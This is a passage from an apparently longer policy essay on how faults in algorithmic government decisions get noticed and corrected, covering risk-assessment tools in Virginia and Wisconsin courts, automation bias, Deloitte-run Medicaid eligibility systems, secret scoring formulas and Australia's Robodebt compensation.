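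In the early 2000s Virginia added two risk assessment tools to its sentencing guidelines, one to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail or prison and one to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final say. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These people were alike in nearly everything except the advice the judge received. A nonviolent offender just inside the low-risk group was 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than one just outside it, and got a sentence about 23% shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion from jail or prison.

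The tool mostly redistributed punishment. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones, while the overall incarceration rate stayed about the same. If the scores had given judges useful information about risk, reoffending should have fallen, but the two researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (2024) likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

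Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so nearly every risk tool gives youth a lot of weight. But many judges treat youth as a reason for mercy, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and their sentences became 53% longer. Because judges didn't always follow the recommendations, the actual increases were 4 points and 12%, roughly a quarter of the simulated ones.

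The judges were pursuing a purpose that the designers had left out, so it would be odd to call this a failure to correct them. They weren't disputing that young people are more likely to reoffend, and a more accurate formula would not have changed their minds. However, the same freedom allowed less defensible departures from the score. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparity across the state, but it grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. One reason was that judges there were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

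The sex offender tool's only formal consequence was to authorize longer sentences, but average sentences fell, the opposite of the intended effect. Perhaps a low score gave judges some political protection when they wanted to be lenient, which is similar to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

### A randomized trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested its tool, the Public Safety Assessment, before deciding whether to rely on it, which is rare. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly chose half of the county's first court hearings. In those hearings, the court commissioner, who makes the initial release decision, received the assessment and a recommendation based on it, either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without depositing money. In the other half, the commissioner decided without the tool, but the researchers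 could still work out what it would have recommended.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5% of the time when they had.

Dutch probation workers usually agreed with OxRec, but they might have reached most of those judgments without it. Only a comparison with officials who haven't seen the score can measure how much it changes decisions.

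Comparing the commissioners' errors was harder. When a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. Random assignment gets around the problem. Let *p* be the share of all defendants who would misbehave on a signature bond, *c* the share who get cash bail, and *m* the share who get a signature bond and do misbehave. Then *p* − *m* of the defendants would have misbehaved but got cash bail, which means that *c* − (*p* − *m*) got cash bail unnecessarily. Adding both kinds of mistake gives

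error rate = *m* + *c* − (*p* − *m*) = *c* − *p* + 2*m*

Nobody knows *p*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Commissioners set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the tool and 25.6% with it, and the difference in error rates was too small to distinguish from zero. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) had found suggestive signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for risky men. In the 2024 analysis, the tool did not significantly change accuracy for either sex.

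*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the tool's output, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. Yet 28% of all defendants in the tool group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

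Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones, so the commissioners may not have learned much from the scores. The researchers also estimate that cash bail changes the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime or missed hearings, because the decision it informed had so little effect on either.

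| | Difference in the advice | Difference in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, after June 2011 | 13 points instead of 14 | Release without money bail up 12.7 points |
| Virginia, nonviolent felonies | Just inside the low-risk group instead of just outside | Incarceration down 6 points |
| Dane County, cases where the tool favored cash bail | Commissioner sees the recommendation | Cash bail up 8.3 points |

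In all three places, changing the advice changed the decision for between one in seventeen and one in eight defendants. A faulty tool would therefore have harmed few of the people it misjudged, and repairing it would have helped few of them. This limited influence was fortunate in Dane County, where the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, well above the commissioners' own rate, and following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail. Replacing the commissioners with a large language model would also have produced worse decisions, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues, though a test from 2024 is weak evidence about the models available now.

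### When the official is supposed to catch the mistake

An official with the final say protects people from a tool's mistakes only if they can tell when the tool is wrong. Psychologists call the main obstacle automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. It can make people follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a simulated flying task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, people whose automated aid failed to flag certain events responded correctly to only 59% of them. People working without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events, and both groups had instruments that showed what was happening.

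Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct category 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 46% of the time, and the least experienced did so 20% of the time.

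These results may seem hard to square with the stubborn judges of Kentucky and Virginia. But an official can ignore good advice in some cases and accept bad advice in others. Overruling the tool frequently is no help unless the official overrules it more often when it is wrong. Let *e* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, *a* the share of those wrong recommendations that the official overrules, and *b* the share of correct recommendations that the official overrules by mistake. If there are only two possible decisions, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

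*e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

Suppose an official overrules 30% of a tool's wrong recommendations and 5% of its correct ones. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time, the final error rate is 24.5% (21% from wrong recommendations the official approves and 3.5% from correct ones the official overrules), so the official's review reduces errors. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the final error rate is 11.5% (7% + 4.5%), and the office would make fewer mistakes if the official approved everything.

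The same formula shows how much repairing the tool improves the final decisions. If the official's habits stay the same, each percentage point that programmers cut from *e* lowers the final error rate by 1 − *a* − *b* points, which is 0.65 points for this official. For an official who approves everything, *a* and *b* are both zero, so the final error rate falls by the full point. An official who ignores the tool and is right 80% of the time has an *a* of 0.8 and a *b* of 0.2, so the repair doesn't change the final error rate. Catching more of the wrong recommendations therefore unavoidably reduces the benefit of repairing the tool.

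Evidence from many settings fits this arithmetic. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were more accurate than the AI and worsen them where they were less accurate. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues discussed earlier, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. So as tools improve, giving people the final decision is increasingly likely to add mistakes.

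Governments have relied heavily on human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe it. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because a nominal human check makes a flawed tool look safe and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official overseeing it. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) likewise concludes from Green's review that the reviewer may legitimize the output instead of correcting it.

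Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before the public and its representatives approve a tool, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The demand is sensible, but few agencies could meet it now. Dane County spent years on a randomized trial and still could not show that a commissioner using the tool did better than a commissioner alone.

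### What reviewers need

The usual reply to Green is that oversight fails because institutions do it badly, and that reviewers with enough time, information and authority can catch errors. The best evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. They found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

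The hotline staff could compare the score with the family's records and the caller's account. A Kentucky judge heard only one of three words during a short telephone call. The judge had full authority but no way of noticing that an officer had failed to verify a job. The minority of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study who did better than the algorithm also seemed to use relevant information that it lacked.

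This makes oversight by individual reviewers a reasonable defense against bad data in a particular file but a poor one against a bad formula. A score of 2 for a family with a long record of abuse looks strange. But OxRec's swapped formulas shifted most estimates by only a few points, too little for a reviewer to notice even with more time on the file. An official reading one file at a time also cannot see that a tool overestimates the risk of a whole group.

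When rules are coded into software, an official may know the right answer but have no practical way to act on it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a program that a Dutch municipality uses to apply the rules on welfare benefits. According to the municipality's public register, caseworkers make the final decision. But when the researchers mapped the system with municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups, the participants identified hazards that were not apparent from the register, including wrongful refusals and people being unable to contest them. As Dedyaev points out, a caseworker could once soften a rule for one person. Once the rule is in the software, softening it may require changing the program.

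### What happens to skill

Reviewing also depends on skills that people may lose if they seldom decide alone. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. A benefits officer has a similar task in noticing that a program has gone wrong.

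The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

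A loss of six points within three months is alarming, but the study was a before-and-after comparison at four clinics, not a randomized trial. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier or used the AI for the more suspicious cases. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but a single study of this kind can't establish how much skill the doctors lost or whether they would soon regain it.

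In a randomized experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterward, while those without one scored 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who just had it write the code. The programmers with the assistant learned less rather than losing skills they already had, but the result for a public office could be similar. Staff who arrive after the tool may never learn to decide without it, and as older colleagues retire, fewer people remain who could recognize a bad recommendation.

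No one seems to have made comparable measurements for judges, probation workers or benefits officers. This gap is serious because agencies rely on these people both to catch errors and to take over when a tool fails. When the Dutch probation service suspended OxRec, it fell back on the judgment of workers who had been told in training that their judgment was comparable to a coin toss.

### Correcting a person and a program together

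Most of the advantages of software described in earlier sections apply only to the program itself. Inspectors could rerun OxRec's formulas as often as they liked, but they could not test in the same way how probation workers responded to the results. When a program advises an official, the errors that harm people come from the program and the official together, and the official's part is as hard to test as it was before the program was introduced.

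Correcting a program can also make decisions worse for a while if staff had learned to compensate for its errors. Suppose experienced probation workers had noticed that a tool gave detained people scores that were too low, and had learned to add about five points. Their final judgments would have been roughly right. After a programmer fixed the formula, their judgments would be worse until somebody told them to stop adding the points. Newer colleagues who had taken the score at face value would improve immediately. A software update can reach every office overnight, but staff also need to know which scores were wrong, in which direction and by how much.

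To find out whether decisions have improved, the institution has to study them, preferably by withholding the new version from a random share of cases. This takes far longer than testing a program. Dane County's trial began in mid-2017, and the summary of its final report is dated January 2024, six and a half years later, which is nearly as long as OxRec's faults went unnoticed.

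## Who has the power to order a change

A widely known fault can keep producing wrong decisions until somebody with authority orders a repair. Congress had the authority to change the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine, but took fifteen years to do so after the Sentencing Commission's first report. When a company runs an agency's software, authority is often split, and a person who can overturn a decision may be unable to order a change to the program that made it.

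An automatic update of the income limits wrongly moved a Texas woman with disabilities to a less generous benefit, so she had to start paying part of her medical bills. Staff at the state agency agreed that this was a mistake, but one of them asked her lawyer to go through with a formal hearing because the request to repair her record was still waiting in the computer department's queue. In June 2023, the hearing officer gave the agency ten days to restore the benefit. The agency took until November, and in January another automatic update removed the benefit again.

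This account comes from Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), in which Upturn and two other advocacy groups asked the commission to investigate the company behind the Texas system. The groups chose cases that supported their complaint, so this case doesn't show how common the problem is. But they also quote federal auditors, who reported that about 100,000 eligible Texans had lost coverage because of system errors.

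### Deloitte's eligibility systems

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. The federal government and the states pay for it, and each state uses software to work out who qualifies. Twenty-five states have awarded contracts for that software to the consulting firm Deloitte, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. The contracts are worth at least $6 billion, far more than any competitor's. Some of the systems also decide who gets food assistance.

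These systems mostly run on coded rules, which should be easy to repair but are intricate. Tennessee has more than 40 eligibility categories. Three of them cover people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, and each counts income differently. Suppose the income limit is $900 a month, and a man gets $1,300 from Social Security, including $200 in cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI. One category, known as Pickle, ignores only the increases, so his income counts as $1,100 and he doesn't qualify. Another covers people whose disability began before they were 22 and who lost SSI because they started to receive benefits on a parent's record. It ignores all of that Social Security income, so he would qualify easily. If he belongs in that category but the program puts him in Pickle, it will end his insurance even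 though its arithmetic is correct.

This happened to Michael Hill in 2019, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes. Tennessee had just moved its records into TEDS, a new system built by Deloitte.

### The path of a change request

Suppose a caseworker notices that a program has ended a new mother's coverage after two months, when she is entitled to twelve. The caseworker can often correct that one case by hand. Correcting the program takes seven steps, and someone can delay the request at each one.

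| Step | What happens | Who can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The caseworker files a help-desk ticket | A caseworker who fixes the case and reports nothing, or a help desk that closes the ticket |
| Triage | Agency officials rank the request against others | The officials, by giving it a low priority |
| Estimate | The vendor works out how many hours the change needs | The vendor, by answering late or high |
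| Contract | The agency finds the hours or buys more | Budget officials, and the federal agency that pays most of the bill |
| Build | Programmers write the change | The vendor, by assigning few people |
| Test | Staff run old and invented cases | Either side, if the results look wrong |
| Release | The change goes into a scheduled update | The official who approves the update |

According to Upturn, a caseworker in Colorado contacted the help desk in August 2024 after the system refused coverage to a woman with a high-risk pregnancy without giving a reason. The help desk replied that this was a known problem and that a fix was due in October.

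KFF Health News reports that Texas has a waiting list of several years for changes. Officials set priorities partly by how many people a fault affects, so one that seriously harms a few people may wait behind one that inconveniences thousands. Meanwhile, staff use workarounds, which are instructions for getting the right result by hand. Texas had 45 of them in 2023, and the oldest had been in use for nearly 14 years.

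Florida shows how much depends on the vendor's estimate. In 2023 two advocacy groups sued the state, partly because its notices did not explain why people were losing Medicaid. About a month later the state asked Deloitte what it would take to change the notices. Deloitte estimated roughly 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 hours the state sets aside each year for all its revisions. The Deloitte manager in charge of the system acknowledged at trial that extra hours mean more revenue. Deloitte later estimated 12,000 hours for a narrower set of changes, which fit within the yearly allowance.

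The best-documented cost of a change comes from Kentucky. Beverly Likens lost her coverage there in June 2023, and a fault blocked her new online application. A lawyer quickly got her benefits restored. Officials submitted a change order by September and negotiated it with Deloitte, and the first part took effect in April 2024, ten months after she lost coverage. The whole change took more than 3,500 hours and cost $522,455, or a little under $150 an hour. At that rate, Florida's first estimate would have come to about $4.2 million. Georgia had 35 change requests in 2023 that Deloitte expected to take more than 104,000 hours, which would cost about $15.5 million at the same rate.

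Even a software release may not correct existing cases. In April 2022, Georgia identified a fault that made the state take back too much from some families who had been overpaid, sometimes their entire food benefit. The fix was installed almost two years later, in February 2024. It corrected the program but not the amounts already on file, so the state needed a separate change request to update the affected cases, which may have numbered more than 25,000.

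### Defect or change?

Deloitte says it repairs defects without charge and bills for changes, so whether the two sides class a repair as a defect or a change can decide whether it has to go through the whole queue. In software contracts, a defect is usually a departure from the agreed design. If the program follows the design and the design breaks the law, the vendor can say that it delivered what the state ordered.

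In 2022 Florida extended coverage after childbirth from two months to twelve, but in April 2023 officials discovered that the system was sometimes still ending it after two. A state employee called this a glitch. Deloitte's manager testified at the Florida trial that he did not believe it was a defect, though the company had dealt with it free of charge. Upturn and its partners, quoting the same trial, say that Deloitte did nothing about it for a year and then only made the screen display the date the pregnancy ended, to remind staff to extend the coverage themselves. The manager also described a separate fault that stopped the system from loading more than 24 rows of a person's history. Deloitte fixed it in November 2023, but he did not know how many people it had affected.

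States have their own reasons to avoid the word "defect", since admitting one means admitting that they may have refused insurance to people who were entitled to it. Kentucky's agency described the fault in the Likens case as a "limitation of the system" and paid for the change. Tennessee's Medicaid agency says it does not pay to fix its vendor's errors. Still, the maximum Deloitte could earn from changes outside the original Tennessee contract rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years. The agency attributed the increase to modernization and new federal requirements.

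Colorado bargained harder and had enough power to get money back from Deloitte, but its notices apparently got worse. In 2020 auditors found errors in 67% of the notices they sampled, including one dated December 2019 that asked for information by September 2011. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America* reports that the state's top Medicaid official told lawmakers she was in intense negotiations with Deloitte, and that the company later credited the state with $5 million toward further work. In 2023 auditors found problems in 90% of the notices they sampled.

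### Tennessee in court

In Tennessee, the authority to order changes was less divided, but changes were still slow. Kimberly Hagan, the state Medicaid agency's director of member services, testified that she had the final say in the design of TEDS and still made the final decision on updates.

| Fault | Starting point | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The agency did not recheck lost SSI with the federal government before ending coverage | Launch in 2019 | 2020 |
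| Notices cited 95 pages of rules instead of the rule that applied | August 2019, when the state's rules became final | December 2022 |
| TEDS did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for widows and widowers | Launch in 2019 | April 2023 |
| Renewal forms did not ask about SSI that a person used to receive | Launch in 2019 | September 2023 |

The delay in adding the citation is the most telling, because nobody had to work out a complicated rule. Hagan testified that the agency had recognized in August 2019 that it had to cite a specific rule, but put other changes first. A faster vendor would not have helped much, because the agency itself had decided to postpone the request.

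States suspended most removals from Medicaid during the pandemic, from March 2020 to April 2023, so faults that wrongly ended coverage did much less harm and some of these delays were less serious than they look. TEDS began loading the missing markers the month removals resumed. But people had already lost their insurance in 2019. DiJuana Davis and her five children lost theirs because TEDS had merged their records with another family's and the agency was writing to the wrong address. The hospital canceled surgery that the agency had already approved. Hagan blamed the rules that the agency and Deloitte had designed together for moving the data, and a worker's typing error in 2017.

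Thirty-five children and adults brought a class action in 2020. The state argued that TEDS was designed to check every category, even if bad data or worker error sometimes led to the wrong answer. In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw rejected this argument, holding that the agency could not separate itself from its software or its workers. He called its response to the known faults "lethargic" and ruled that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The state won on several other points.

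The ruling established that the state had broken the law but did not order it to change anything. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the decision was not final and could not be appealed. The judge had told the two sides to try mediation first, with a hearing on remedies if that failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. Deloitte was not a defendant, so if the court does order a repair, it will order the state to make it, and the state will then have to ask Deloitte to do the work.

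### Who directs whom

Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's human services division, answered the company's critics by telling KFF Health News, "They're not Deloitte systems." He said the states own the technology, direct its operation and decide the policies behind it. He also said that Deloitte has made some changes in a day and others in a month, and that the company often isn't the cause when a repair is delayed. The Tennessee evidence largely supports him, since Hagan had the final say and the agency chose its own priorities.

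But owning a system is of limited use to an agency that cannot work on it. An institution depends on its vendor when it cannot run, inspect or change its system without that vendor. The British Post Office depended on Fujitsu in this way for its accounting software, which Fujitsu ran. State auditors warned Michigan about this in 2010, when they found that Deloitte had not passed on the knowledge and skills the state needed to maintain its eligibility system, Bridges, by itself. By then the original contract of about $70 million had grown by $50 million. Michigan says it can now run Bridges independently, but its latest contract with Deloitte, worth $197.4 million, lasts until 2030.

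KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, published in July 2026, describes one applicant's experience of this arrangement. Marie Noon has a rare form of arthritis and had gone back to work. Michigan has a Medicaid program for disabled people with jobs, and her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, says the state should have counted only half of her earnings. In September 2025 the state refused her application, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. She spent months appealing, paid for her own medicines, and got coverage in January. Kolosova believes Bridges failed to register Noon's disability even though the state already had the information, but she could not get a meeting with officials to find out what had gone wrong. Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies" that routinely denied Medicaid to disabled people, and the state said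 it knew of no widespread problem.

Another fault in Bridges shows that repairs can be quick when the agency wants them. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers told a senior official that the system was enrolling people with disabilities in a plan that covered only family planning and sexual health. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and by January 2025 Bridges was checking every other kind of coverage first. Officials denied to reporters that there had been a problem with the plan until the reporters showed them the lobbyist's email. They then said they had made the change to address advocates' concerns, not to correct an error.

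Divided responsibility delays repair, and may let a fault persist without anyone deciding to keep it, because each party can truthfully say that another has to act first. The agency is waiting for an estimate from the vendor, while the vendor is waiting for an order from the agency. The caseworker sees the wrong result but can't look at the code, and the programmer who could find the cause never meets the applicant.

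The division between states adds to this. Texas and Florida both had trouble with coverage after childbirth, and in Michigan and Tennessee the systems reportedly failed to recognize some adults with disabilities. Smith says each system is custom-built, so a problem in one state often has no bearing on another. Similar problems can have different causes, but Tennessee's system started from Georgia's framework and rules, and Deloitte told Michigan in its bid that the state would benefit from expertise "drawn from across the nation". At the Florida trial, the Deloitte manager said he dealt only with Florida's project and had no details of how other states produced their notices. Mullainathan's point that a software repair spreads easily holds within one installation, but under these contracts a repair reaches other states only if somebody pays for it.

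WUSF's *Senators press Deloitte, other contractors on errors in Medicaid eligibility systems* reports that in October 2025 four senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors about the errors. They asked whether the companies paid a penalty when people lost coverage by mistake, and whether any contract rewarded them for removing people. The answers matter because a vendor that bills by the hour for changes and loses nothing from wrongful refusals has little financial reason to look for faults.

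### Who pays for the software

The federal government pays 90% of what a state spends on designing and installing a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it. If a state negotiates $1 million off the price of a new system, it keeps only $100,000 of the saving. If the same work counts as maintenance, the state's share rises from 10% to 25%. This gives states a reason to prefer new projects to the routine upkeep of old ones.

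The subsidy also makes repairs cheaper for the state. With a 75% federal share, Kentucky's $522,455 change would have cost the state about $131,000, and with a 90% share, about $52,000. Either amount is small for a state government, so cost alone probably doesn't explain a ten-month wait.

The conditions attached to the money may matter more. Menchaca and Mansell (2025) explain in *Don't let work requirements become the next expensive government tech meltdown* that a state must submit a detailed plan for federal approval before it starts. To change the approach or a support contract later, it must seek approval again, which took 43 days on average in 2024. They argue that a state with a legal deadline has no time for both this process and an open competition, so it gives the extra work to the company it already has. They write for the Niskanen Center, a think tank that wants the rules loosened,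 but events since then fit their account.

The tax and spending law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to prove that they work or study, and it gave states until 2027 to adapt their systems. In Iowa, Accenture had estimated that the state's own planned work requirement would cost up to $7 million. By July, the estimate, which now included the federal law's other changes, was about $20.3 million, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. Federal officials said that the contractors had promised discounts through 2028, but Vermont found that its contractor's discount applied only to a product that would have required switching to a new system.

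Kentucky approved its first changes under the federal law on an emergency basis, at a cost of $1.6 million, because the law set a deadline. Without such a deadline, the same state and vendor had needed months to negotiate the repair of an online application form.

As a funder, the federal government can also order corrections in many states at once, which no caseworker or state director can do. In September 2023 federal officials announced that nearly half a million people would regain health coverage, after finding that 30 states had checked eligibility improperly. Many of those people were children who had lost coverage because a parent failed to return a form.

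### Secret formulas

Someone may have the authority to correct a system but be unable to do so because the vendor keeps the formula secret. The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that a scoring tool called COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the tool's vendor treated the weights as a trade secret.

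The court ruled against him because he could check the answers that went into the score, and because the score was only one of several things the judge had considered. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. It also required each score to come with a written warning that the method was secret and that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

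Checking the answers would not have exposed a fault like OxRec's, where the formula was wrong even though the answers were correct. A Dutch defense lawyer could at least have compared the score with the published weights, which Loomis could not do. One of the Wisconsin justices complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked. The court had turned down a request from the company behind COMPAS to submit a brief.

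Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing a tool across many people. In the same year, ProPublica analyzed COMPAS without the formula by comparing thousands of scores with what the defendants later did. Such a comparison can show that a tool treats groups differently, but a prisoner can't use it to check whether the company added up their points correctly.

People who receive care at home have done better in court. In 2011 Idaho's Medicaid program cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. When they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it called the formula a trade secret, though the formula was in the state's own spreadsheet. A federal judge ordered the state to reveal it. The plaintiffs' experts found that the state had discarded most of its records because of missing or faulty data and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that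 the budgets were unreliable enough to violate due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. The state replaced this with a formula that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the lawsuit revealed that the installed software had mishandled cerebral palsy and failed to include problems caused by diabetes. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula because the agency had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The state introduced a different assessment the next year.

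The judge in Arkansas did not need to find that the formula was inaccurate. Courts have more authority over procedure than over the design of a formula, so they may be able to stop a system without being able to correct it. The Idaho and Arkansas formulas also directly determined how much care people got. Loomis had a weaker claim because a judge made the final decision, so the court could treat the score as one consideration among many. An official's final say can therefore make it harder to force the disclosure of a faulty formula. A buyer can avoid this dispute by writing a right of inspection into the contract, and US federal rules on buying AI now address such rights.

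### Authority over officials

Managers can give officials new instructions without a change request. A benefits director who learns that a program ends coverage too early can tell every caseworker that same afternoon to extend it by hand. But caseworkers may forget the instruction or follow it incompletely. A Florida mother said a call center supervisor told her that the system could not renew her coverage automatically and that her caseworker had failed to do it by hand. In Tennessee, a worker who should have checked several places for a man's disability marker looked only in the usual one, did not find it, and started the process of ending his coverage.

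Instructing staff to work around a fault is a very good first response, but it can easily become a reason to put off the repair. Suppose a fault wrongly ends coverage for 100 people a month, and instructed staff catch 80 of those cases. If the repair takes ten months and the agency only waits for it, 1,000 people lose coverage. If the agency also instructs staff at the start, 200 do. With the instruction alone, 20 people would lose coverage every month, and the total would pass 1,000 after a little over four years. If the instruction stayed in use for 14 years, like the oldest workaround in Texas, the total would reach 3,360.

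Officials with more independence are harder to instruct. An appeal court can reverse a federal trial judge's decisions case by case, but only Congress can remove the judge, through impeachment. The judges who hear appeals about Social Security disability benefits work for the Social Security Administration, but they have a union and strong protection against dismissal. David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in fiscal year 2010 and granted benefits in all but four. Colleagues had complained about him for years. He left only in 2011, after the *Wall Street Journal* published his figures, and later admitted taking money from a lawyer whose clients' claims he had approved. The agency had the records and the complaints, as Tennessee did with TEDS, and was just as slow to act.

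That protection exists for a good reason. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration subjected judges who granted a large share of claims to closer review. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court criticized the reviews for pressuring judges to deny more claims. Software has no tenure and can't object, so whoever controls it can make it stricter as easily as they can repair it. In Arkansas, software cut a patient's care from 56 hours to 32. Nurses might have argued if the state had told them to make the same cut.

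## Compensating people for past errors

Repairing a program corrects its future decisions, but it doesn't return what people lost or clear their names. Somebody still has to find the people who were harmed, work out what each of them lost, and pay them. Stored records should make this easier when software made the errors than when officials did. Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain have each tried to compensate tens of thousands of people or more, and three of the four still had claims to pay in late 2026.

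### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated process, later called Robodebt, to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. The program instead took income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period those records covered, often a whole year.

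Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. On a slightly simplified version of the real scale, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight.

| One fortnight without work | True figures | Averaged figures |
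|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt reached A$5,850, although the woman had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people who move on and off benefits seldom have them. She then had to explain the discrepancy herself, perhaps with payslips from years before. If she couldn't, the agency took the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

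The agency claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation.

The software worked as designed, carrying out a calculation that government lawyers had questioned in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculating payments would not change. Members of an appeals tribunal then rejected averaging in many individual cases. The agency did not appeal these decisions, although an appeal might have produced a public ruling, and it kept using the method against everyone else. The judge, Jonathan Beach, thought the illegality was clear by 2017 at the latest, but the scheme ran for another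 two and a half years.

The refunds were fairly simple once the government gave in. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero, and its own records showed who had paid what. Compensation for the harm the debts caused has taken much longer. A settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million. A royal commission then published documents about what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million.

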